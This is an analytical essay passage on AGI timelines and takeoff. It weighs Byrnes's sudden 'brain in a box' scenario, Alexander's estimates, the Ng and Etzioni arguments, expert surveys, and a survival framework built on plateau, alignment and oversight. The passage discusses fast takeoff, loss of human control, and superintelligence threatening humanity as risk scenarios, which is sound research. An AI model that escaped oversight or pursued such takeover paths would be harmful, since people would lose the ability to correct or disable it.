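Some researchers conclude from the same mixture of strengths and weaknesses that AGI is already here. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that language models qualified because they could handle a wide range of topics and tasks, including some their developers never planned for. They compared those models to the first general-purpose computers, which were general despite their many faults.

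In February 2026, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks made the case again in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. They argue that general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth, but not perfection, a human way of thinking or mastery of every field, which no individual person has. They also cite a Turing test in which people who chatted with both GPT-4.5 and a human took the model for the human 73% of the time.

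They are right that many objections demand more of machines than of people. A person who has severe amnesia or often guesses is still intelligent, but couldn't do most jobs without help. An employer who wanted to replace a team of engineers would care about those weaknesses. Their definition requires the breadth of a good conversation partner, while Hendrycks and colleagues require a system to reach the human level in each ability.

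If Chen and colleagues are right, the first step of the scenario has already happened, and every version of the no-path argument is false for their definition of AGI. Superintelligence did not follow within days, which counts against the most extreme takeoff forecasts, but only if the forecasters used "AGI" to mean a system as limited as the models of early 2026. Most people who expect a takeoff mean a machine that can do AI research with little human help.

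### Which versions the results damage

These results weaken the method version of the argument most. Frosst and other sceptics said that machines mainly repeat or enhance what they have seen before. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that proving the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. A language model with a proof checker and an expert guide has now proved the hypothesis. Marcus can count the proof checker Lean as another of the symbolic tools he wanted, but developers already have it.

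The theorems proved in 2026 do not refute a narrower version of the method argument, that training on checkable tasks will not enable a machine to learn a job over several years, handle objects as well as a person, or make sound judgements that nobody can verify. A machine that could not do these things would not be an AGI.

These results weaken the impossibility version less, because its defenders made fewer predictions about mathematics. Lucas accepted that machines could prove theorems within a formal system. Landgrebe and Smith can describe mathematics as another confined setting with fixed rules, like Go. The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues covers only learning from examples of human behaviour, and there was no example of a person proving the Riemann hypothesis.

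The year's results suggest that the distance version may underestimate how fast AI can progress. In August, *Scientific American* wrote in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved". It was proved three months later, years before most forecasters had expected. Progress in memory or practical judgement could be much slower, since neither has anything like Lean. But a defender of the distance version now needs a specific reason to expect slower progress, and the fact that people find a task hard is no longer a good one.

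## Alexander and Byrnes: needing a new method may not buy time

Many people who think that language models cannot become AGI also conclude that AGI is too far off to matter. They assume that finding the necessary new method will take a long time. LeCun and Marcus argue against language models but don't estimate how long the search will take, so their case doesn't support that assumption. The blogger Scott Alexander argues that the search could be short. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks that a new method would also make the takeoff more sudden.

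### Alexander's waiting times

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in May 2026, Alexander grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new idea, and asks how big the idea has to be. He lists the main discoveries that led to today's language models:

- 1950s: neural networks
- 1967: networks with several layers
- 2010: modern deep learning, which trains networks with many layers
- 2017: the transformer, the design behind large language models
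- 2022: chatbots trained on people's feedback
- 2024: models that write out a chain of thought before answering

Alexander treats the list as a family tree and asks where AGI would branch off. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. LeCun thinks the first AGIs may come from deep learning but not from language models, which would require a new idea about as big as the transformer. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which might require an idea as big as deep learning.

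Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects another idea of that size in about nine years, and one as big as deep learning in 16.

His figures fit a simple formula. Suppose that today is equally likely to fall at any point in the wait between two discoveries. If T years have passed since the last one, the chance that the next is more than t years away is

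T / (T + t).

The chance that it comes within T/3 years is therefore 25%, within T years 50%, and within 3T years 75%. For four of the dates on his list, this gives:

| Size of the idea needed | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
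| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Several layers (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander emphasises the 25% chance of a new idea within three to five years, which is about when people who expect language models to become AGI think that will happen. But the same formula gives a 25% chance that an idea as big as the transformer won't arrive until after 2053. A sceptic could accept all of this and still think AGI is probably decades away, though not with much confidence.

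The formula has a mixed record on Alexander's own list. In 1976, nine years after networks with several layers appeared, it would have given even odds that the next big idea would arrive by 1985. That idea, deep learning, came in 2010, and the formula would have given a 21% chance of a wait that long. In 2014 it would have given even odds of another by 2018, and the transformer appeared in 2017. The formula also estimates only when the next idea of a given size will arrive, and that idea might not be the one needed for AGI.

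Alexander nevertheless considers his estimates an upper bound, because the number of AI researchers has grown very quickly and AI will increasingly help them. He also doubts that a new method would need long development. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the computing power now exists. If somebody found a new method in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could soon train a model the size of a human brain.

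He even thinks the best forecast is to extend the current trend. Companies won't risk a new method while bigger language models keep getting better. If the models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try proposals they already have, and then he expects progress to resume where it left off. This expectation is the weakest part of his essay, because the confusion could last decades if none of those proposals works.

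### Byrnes's brain in a box

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. Groups of people can do this, so some algorithm can too. He guesses that researchers will find such an algorithm in 5 to 25 years, and expects superintelligence to follow almost immediately. The post's subtitle, "Brain in a box in a basement", refers to an older scenario in which a small team builds a superintelligence with very little computing power.

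Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units. He thinks it runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts with almost no knowledge. The design has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes that also describes the rest of the body, and it has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this design invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that AI researchers haven't found.

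His estimates of what it would take to turn this core into a superintelligence are extremely low:

- **Research:** 0 to 30 person-years from the point where the method first does something impressive. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, which assumes that language models will need millions of person-years to cover the same distance.
- **Computing power:** a thousandth of what developers used to train language models in 2022, and a single gaming graphics card to run the result at human speed. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so this would be 2 × 10²². Ten of the H100 chips common in data centres could perform that many in about 23 days at full speed.
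- **Time:** two years at most, and possibly a single training run.

Byrnes bases these guesses on a difference in how the systems learn. Language models learn what people know by imitating text. This makes them useful early, but he thinks imitation also limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess. Reaching human-level understanding would be the hard part, and going further would take little more than extra training. Developers could also enlarge the system, speed it up and copy it. He therefore expects a fast takeoff even without recursive self-improvement, which could shorten it further.

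This is also why he expects few warning signs. A new method attracts little money or attention until it does something that language models can't, and he thinks nearly all the work will be done by then. Until that point, it would look like a minor research topic, with published papers about toy problems. Governments could miss it even if they monitored every large data centre, because tens of thousands of groups would have enough computing power to use the method once they knew about it.

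The brain shows that a much more efficient way of learning exists, but not that a small team could get it working within months, because even a short algorithm can be very hard to find and refine. Byrnes's claim about imitation also looks weaker than it did in 2025. In July 2026 he still held, in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, that language models get their abilities mainly from imitation. Since then, the models have proved theorems that no person had been able to prove, so imitation has not limited them to existing knowledge in areas where a computer can check the results.

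### The case for a gradual arrival

Several commenters on Byrnes's post accept that AGI may need a new method but doubt that it would arrive so suddenly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that weaker versions of the method would come first, and that developers could combine them with language models, train them on human text and run them on huge computer clusters. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use far more computing power to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

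Greenblatt also doubts that a method with a simple core would take little research to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but developing them took many years. Chess and Go programs also took years to get from the level of ordinary players to that of the best.

He estimates that AlphaZero gained two to four standard deviations of human skill for every tenfold increase in computing power. Going from a skilled player, two standard deviations above the median, to one far beyond any human, at 7.5, would then take roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing. For AI that has reached the level of top human experts, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that rate held for the whole climb, the increase would be

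10^(5.5/1.2) ≈ 38,000.

Whether this would slow a takeoff depends on how much computing power the first version needs. If a skilled system took only 2 × 10²² operations to train, as Byrnes's estimate suggests, 38,000 times as many would be about 8 × 10²⁶. That is about 40 times as many as GPT-4's training took, and the largest companies could afford it. If the first version already needed a huge cluster, they would have to build far more computing power, which would take years.

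Another commenter points out that evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful. The brain may therefore combine about 20 separate ideas, and a machine with only some of them might be very expensive to run or no more capable than an unskilled worker. Byrnes answers that a machine without all the essential parts wouldn't do anything that language models can't. Someone else compares this to copying a steam engine, which engineers developed through a series of cruder engines that worked. A person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

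Research on language models offers some evidence for both sides. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested key innovations from that period on small models and could account for less than a factor of ten. Their summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reports that most of the gains came from innovations that help more as computing power increases. This supports Byrnes's view that people overstate how much a long series of small improvements has contributed (*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, 2026). But it also suggests that a new method might need a large cluster to show its full strength, which other people would be more likely to notice.

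Greenblatt's scenario is more reassuring than Byrnes's because people would have time to study weaker systems and react. But even two or three years of visible progress from human-level AI to superintelligence would be a fast takeoff.

### Dreyfus and the long wait after symbolic AI

The best precedent for expecting a long delay is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules for a computer to follow. He was largely right about the method's limits, and decades passed before another method succeeded.

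In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. Simon and Allen Newell led an AI programme at RAND, an American research organisation. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, who worked there, to evaluate the programme.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) described a pattern of early success followed by stagnation. In 1960 a ten-year-old beginner beat Newell and Simon's chess program in 35 moves. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years, but machines still could not produce high-quality translations.

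Dreyfus thought these failures all happened because rules require definite facts, which are rarely available in everyday life. Someone who bets on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner. Nobody can list every fact that could matter. A program that checked them all would never finish, and one that ignored most of them would sometimes miss something a person would notice.

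Language poses a similar problem. The meaning of a word depends on the words around it, and their meanings depend on it. A program that has to settle the meaning of every other word before it can settle the meaning of any one word will never settle any. People avoid this by leaving meanings vague until they need to be more precise.

AI researchers were not impressed. Seymour Papert, a leading figure in the field, accused Dreyfus of reviving "the old game of generating curious arguments" in a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). But 56 years after Dreyfus's paper, Brachman and Levesque wrote in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) that arguably no AI system had ever had much general common sense.

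Dreyfus was wrong about digital computers, however. He believed major progress on everyday language and other informal tasks would require an entirely different kind of machine. Language models run on digital computers, yet they can handle words whose meanings depend on one another without using explicit rules. A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers and repeatedly revises all the lists in light of one another, so it doesn't have to settle the meaning of any one word first. Schuering and Schmid, in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, note that deep learning can now perform image and text tasks at human level. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) accepts that transformers appear to have solved the mechanical problem Dreyfus identified, but objects that they calculate what is relevant without caring about it. This objection may matter for a theory of understanding, but it doesn't show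 that a machine will perform badly.

The basic idea behind the successful method already existed when Dreyfus wrote. The perceptron, a simple neural network, dates from the 1950s. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) describes how Papert and Marvin Minsky attacked it for failing to compute simple functions such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. A perceptron with one layer answers yes when

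w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ,

where each input x is 0 or 1. To answer yes when only one input is on, it needs w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. To answer no when neither is on, it needs θ ≥ 0. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so it also answers yes when both are on, which is wrong. A second layer solves the problem. The proof was correct for one kind of neural network, but it gave no reason to abandon the others.

According to *A Historical Interaction between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (2022), Dreyfus limited his criticism to symbolic AI in the 1980s and had some hopes for neural networks. He died in 2017, the year the transformer appeared and, as Martin and Williams note in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, before generative AI came into wide use. By Alexander's dates, modern deep learning came 45 years after Dreyfus's paper, and the first chatbots came 57 years after it.

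### Which precedent fits now

Deep learning arrived 45 years after Dreyfus's critique, but the transformer took only seven more. The shorter gap seems the better guide today, because most causes of the longer one have gone. In the 1960s, researchers lacked the computing power, digital data and training methods to make large neural networks work. They now have all three, and could use much of this for other kinds of neural network. No amount of money could have bought enough computing in 1965 to train a model with as many operations as a human brain performs in a lifetime. One commenter on Byrnes's post estimated that this cost about $200,000 in 2025.

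Spending has changed just as much. The $16 million that American agencies spent on machine translation is roughly $170 million in today's money. LeCun's company alone reportedly raised $1 billion in its first round to develop an alternative to language models.

AI may also help researchers look for a new method. Byrnes expects language models to remain useful tools for researchers, like search engines. To explain how everyone could have missed a simple core of intelligence, he compared it to the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize. In November 2026 Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Claude, which supplied a central idea. Finding a new way to learn is a different kind of problem, because researchers have to test ideas by experiment and can't confirm them with a proof checker. But the proof makes it harder to assume that language models will be only tools.

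There are still reasons to allow for a long wait. Most of the money goes into language models, and Alexander himself expects companies to avoid riskier ideas while those models keep improving. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for more than a century without working out how the cortex learns. The history of neural networks shows that a good idea can be in print for decades before anyone makes it work. Alexander's formula gives a 25% chance that an idea as big as deep learning will take more than 48 years, about as long as the wait after Dreyfus. Given how much conditions have changed, that chance seems high but not absurd.

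### What a missing method implies about takeoff

If the method version of the no-path argument is sound, AGI is less likely to arrive in the next few years, and forecasts that extrapolate from the progress of language models are less reliable. But the argument gives no reason to expect a long delay between AGI and superintelligence, because we could know that language models are the wrong method without knowing how quickly the right one would improve.

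A new method could even make a fast takeoff more likely. Its developers could use the data centres built for language models, so they might scale a small prototype into a very large system within months. People would also have had less time to study how such systems behave, and safety techniques designed for language models might not work on them.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI by 2040 and, if it arrives, a 50% chance that superintelligence would soon follow. The chance of both is then 30%. Marcus persuades her that language models are a dead end, and she lowers the chance of AGI by 2040 to 40%. But Byrnes persuades her that a new method would improve very suddenly, and she raises the chance that superintelligence would soon follow to 75%. The chance of both is still 30%. These numbers are made up, and Greenblatt might persuade her to lower the 75% again, but he would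 do so with arguments about how new methods develop, which the case against language models doesn't provide.

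## Etzioni and Ng: general AI is too far off to worry about now

Alexander and Byrnes doubt that a missing idea will delay AGI for long. The AI researchers Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni took the opposite view in 2015 and 2016, arguing that superintelligence was too far off to worry about yet. Theirs is the best-known case for the distance version of the no-path argument. Ng was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, and Etzioni was chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI.

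### Overpopulation on Mars

In *The case against killer robots*, a 2015 Splinter interview, Ng said that he doesn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he doesn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People may settle and overcrowd Mars in a few hundred years, and overpopulation there will then be a pressing problem, but nobody can do anything useful about it today. He thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that".

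Ng repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016. According to Fortune (2016), he added that he didn't object to committees that study the danger, but didn't want to be on one. Ng wrote in a Quora answer (*Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*) that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to misallocate resources "to address a phantom". He thought job losses were a more serious problem.

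Ng's forecast relied on a version of the method argument. Translation programs were trained on far more English and Chinese than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people, so he concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. That was a fair criticism of the methods of 2015, but it was no reason to expect human-level AI to take centuries. Ng also wrote on Quora that nobody could predict when a breakthrough would come.

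Ng's comparison with Mars also depends on trouble building up slowly. A colony of 1,000 people that doubled every 25 years would take about 500 years to reach a billion, so the colonists would have centuries to prepare after they landed. If AGI corresponds to the landing, superintelligence would have to take a long time to follow for the comparison to work. In a fast takeoff, people would have at most a few years to prepare.

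### Etzioni's survey

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a one-question survey on Etzioni's behalf to its fellows, researchers it honours for long and significant contributions to the field. Etzioni asked about timing, whereas the association's 2025 survey was about whether scaling up current methods would produce AGI. He quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when the fellows thought "we will achieve" it.

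According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of the 193 fellows replied, or 41%. They could choose among four answers:

| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September. He treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and 92.5% of the answers fell into that category. According to the article's subtitle, few of the people who should know believe AI is a threat to humanity.

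### Dafoe and Russell's reply

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that autumn. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, they pointed out that Etzioni had not asked the fellows about any threat. Russell, one of the best-known people warning about superintelligence, had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey. Bostrom had also written that he thought the dates in expert surveys gave too little weight to late arrival.

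Bostrom had asked about the danger in an earlier survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. Dafoe and Russell added that most respondents also thought the chance of human-level AI would not reach 50% for more than 25 years. The two surveys therefore agreed about dates, but only Bostrom's covered the danger, and it found considerable concern. Dafoe and Russell remarked that Etzioni could equally well have used the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

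They also argued that a catastrophe should not be ignored just because it is more than 25 years away, since the same reasoning would justify ignoring climate change. They doubted that experts can safely rule out a breakthrough. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the prospect of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

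The story about Rutherford shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong, but it is a single, hand-picked example. Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction of a computer chess champion within ten years was wrong in the other direction. The objection to the question Etzioni asked is much stronger. A fellow who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence within 25 years and one who expected it in the year 3000 would both have chosen "more than 25 years" as the most likely answer.

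In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He wrote that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data, and that his article had provided some. He did not explain why expecting superintelligence to arrive late shows a lack of worry about it.

### The wait for AGI and the wait after it

Etzioni's question combined two periods, the time until AGI and the time from AGI to superintelligence. Someone who expected AGI in 2017 and superintelligence 30 years later would have given the same answer as someone who expected AGI in 2046 and superintelligence the next year. The difference matters because people can study a machine with human-level abilities only in the second period, before a far more capable one exists.

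The timelines below show four possible futures. G marks the arrival of AGI, S marks superintelligence, and each character stands for two years.

```
2026      2046      2066      2086      2106      2126
|----GS
|----G-------------------S
|-----------------------------GS
|-----------------------------G-------------------S
```

Evidence that AGI is 60 years away would rule out the top two futures, but it would not show whether superintelligence would follow AGI by two years or by 40, which is the difference between the bottom two.

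The two periods could still be connected. If AGI takes 60 years because every improvement is hard, later improvements will probably be hard too. But if it takes that long because one idea is missing, progress could be very fast once someone finds it, as Byrnes argues. A distant date fits both explanations, so the date alone does not show how long the second period will be.

Etzioni later gave a better reason for waiting. He argued that certain achievements would warn people that AGI was coming, as a dying canary warns miners of gas, and leave them plenty of time to build safeguards. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives his examples: fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, programs that work out for themselves what problem to learn, and limited versions of the Turing test. He thought it would be too late to start building safeguards once machines passed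 the full Turing test.

Some of these signs have now appeared. Waymo runs driverless taxis, and GPT-4.5 passed for human in the Turing test that Chen and colleagues cited. Either it is time to prepare by Etzioni's own standard, or he chose poor warning signs, and neither is a reason to wait for clearer ones.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

If experts reliably predicted when AI would gain new abilities, their forecast that general AI is far off would be good evidence. The best test of their reliability so far comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 participants forecast threats to humanity and related developments. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers compare 38 sets of forecasts with what happened.

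The table shows the average probability that each group gave to the AI results that occurred. The three benchmarks test mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
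| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable energy to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Their underestimate of AI therefore wasn't part of a general habit of caution.

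Later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. AI solved one in less than two years. Todd himself had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, yet he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He also forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but the best model had reached 94% by September.

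Other predictions were too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which had passed their deadlines by September. Of those five, only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The four that failed were that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. These few prominent predictions are not a representative sample.

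The American public also predicted an early date. Its answers in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* imply a 50% chance that such intelligence will exist by 2026. In a much older example, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted in 1909 that the rate of technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, according to Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025).

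People have mostly underestimated how soon AI would get high scores and solve problems, and overestimated how soon it would replace workers. Todd notes that AI had not yet had large effects on employment or the whole economy, as most forecasters had predicted. By his count, AI companies' leaders did fairly well, since what they promised within six months usually happened within six to 18 months.

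This record makes it hard to defend a confident forecast that AGI is centuries away, but it doesn't show that AGI is close. A machine can win a mathematics medal and still lack the memory and practical judgement that a job requires. Being right about the near future also doesn't seem to qualify anyone to judge the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no connection between how accurate people's short-term forecasts were and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

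### What experts expect now

Experts now expect general AI sooner than they did in 2016. The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2016 survey, their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by about 2062. Scott Alexander emphasised on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, that the individual answers varied widely. Some researchers were practically certain of strong AI by 2035, while others saw at most a 20% chance by 2100.

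In the 2022 survey, the date for even odds was 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers that put the date at 2047, 13 years earlier.

The wording of the question made an even larger difference. Grace and colleagues asked other participants when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the date for a 50% chance was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. A 69-year gap between the answers to such similar questions suggests that many researchers had no stable estimate.

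*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports newer estimates from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, but expected it by 2047. The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in their jobs, and that costs no more than five times as much as they do.

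Multiplying the 80% by these later chances gives a rough estimate of a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If learning to control AGI takes 13 years or more, even work that began in 2026 has about a 20% chance of finishing too late.

The panel answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026, before most of the year's mathematical results. During those weeks, an Anthropic model completed software tasks of about three hours with 80% success, a level the panel had expected only around the end of the year. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. Others still disagree, and a date that early needs evidence that AI can speed up its own development.

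Many people who expect general AI to take a long time are still worried about it. In the 2023 survey, half of the researchers who replied put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes a former president of the AAAI, Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part because he thought the questions assumed the outlook of people who fear extinction. About 20,000 researchers were invited and roughly one in seven replied, and those who were worried may have been more willing to answer.

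Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports another survey, which found that over half of the AI researchers questioned would slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Surveys like these can have unrepresentative samples, but they make it hard to infer from a late predicted date for general AI that experts see nothing to worry about.

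The panel expects serious harm from AI well before it is confident of AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Such an event could be far smaller than a catastrophe for humanity, and it would not require AGI.

### A plateau that lasts

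Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, published in 2025, ask how humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years. They describe four ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful.
- **Alignment:** very powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
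- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

A technical plateau would require very little of people, because the dangerous machines would never exist. But Ng's forecast does not describe a plateau. If dangerous AI arrives after 500 years, the barrier will only have delayed it, and people will then need a ban, alignment or oversight. For a plateau, something like the impossibility version would have to be true, or people would have to fail permanently to find the right method. The definition of a plateau also requires the barrier to stop terrorists from using AI to destroy humanity, which is a stronger condition than the absence of AGI.

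Cappelen and colleagues raise three difficulties for the plateau. AI that reached roughly the human level could improve itself beyond it. Even without superintelligence, millions of human-level AIs that controlled much of the economy and many weapons could come into conflict with people. And AI seems to be on its way to human level, because models have improved predictably and gained new abilities as developers used more computing power.

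The first two difficulties assume that AI reaches the human level, which the no-path argument denies. They are objections to the view that AI will stop improving once it equals people, but not to the views of Ng or of Landgrebe and Smith. Only the evidence of recent progress addresses their views directly. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that language models may never learn to plan well and that developers may run out of human text. They reply that such obstacles could matter for decades but are unlikely to last for millennia.

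That reply is convincing if the obstacle is a weakness of one method, since researchers would have thousands of years to find another. It would fail against a proof that no method can work, but the attempts at such a proof have serious gaps. A permanent plateau is therefore possible, but people can't safely count on it.

### What a 10% chance leaves

Suppose someone is 90% confident that nobody will build AGI this century. That still leaves a 10% chance that somebody will. If she also thinks that superintelligence would then have a 50% chance of following soon, and that people would have a 20% chance of losing control of it, the chance of the whole chain is

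0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01, or 1%.

The last two values are made up. If they stay the same, her confidence about AGI has the following effect:

| Confidence that AGI will not come this century | Chance of the whole chain |
|---|---|
| 20%, the median expert's figure in 2026 | 8% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 0.01% |

A confidence of 99.9% that AGI will not arrive this century is hard to justify. Suppose someone has an argument that AGI is more than a century away, and is 99% sure that the argument is sound. If they would give AGI a 50% chance of arriving this century if the argument is unsound, they must give it at least a 0.5% chance overall. To reach 99.9% confidence, they would need to be almost certain of the argument or have separate reasons to expect a delay.

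Cappelen and colleagues similarly multiply their estimates of the chance that each of the four ways of surviving fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At 90% each, it is about 66%, and at 10% each, it is one in 10,000.

They also consider someone who thinks that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding dangerous AI through a technical or cultural plateau. To put the chance of destruction at 5% or less, this person must believe that alignment or oversight would work at least 75% of the time if there were no plateau, because 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. So even someone fairly confident of a plateau needs a good reason to expect that people could control powerful AI, and the no-path argument doesn't provide one.

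### Invented numbers and limited attention

A sceptic can fairly reply that multiplying invented numbers produces another invented number. In the example with 90% confidence, suppose the chance that superintelligence follows soon is between 10% and 90%, and the chance of losing control is between 5% and 50%. The result then ranges from 0.05% to 4.5%, a 90-fold difference that is too wide for setting a budget. If people also treat human extinction as infinitely bad, any probability above zero seems to justify any expense, which is absurd.

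Cappelen and colleagues' starting point also affects their result. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) notes that most discussions assume humanity will survive and ask how likely a catastrophe is, while this one assumes destruction and looks for ways to avoid it. If their list omits a way of surviving, the multiplication makes destruction look more likely than it is. They acknowledge that the calculation could include other survival stories.

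But any decision about a danger implies a rough probability, even if nobody writes it down. A government that spends nothing on a danger is acting as if the chance were close to zero, and that judgement also needs support. A 1% chance of catastrophe matters even if the stakes are finite, since people routinely insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that. The uncertainty is a better reason for cheap precautions and more research than for panic or inaction.

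Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, warn that a focus on human extinction in the distant future may keep people from dealing with the harm that AI does to society today. Swoboda and colleagues set out a related argument, the Argument from Human Frailty, which holds that serious harm is more likely to come from people who believe the hype about AI, make bad decisions with it, or let existing problems slowly get worse. If so, those problems deserve attention before the risk of a takeover by superintelligence.

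These concerns are a good reason not to let superintelligence dominate AI policy, but they don't justify ignoring it. Testing AI systems before release and investigating accidents can reduce present harms and help people control more capable machines later. Research useful only against superintelligence competes more directly for money and talent, so the case for it depends more on how soon AGI might arrive.

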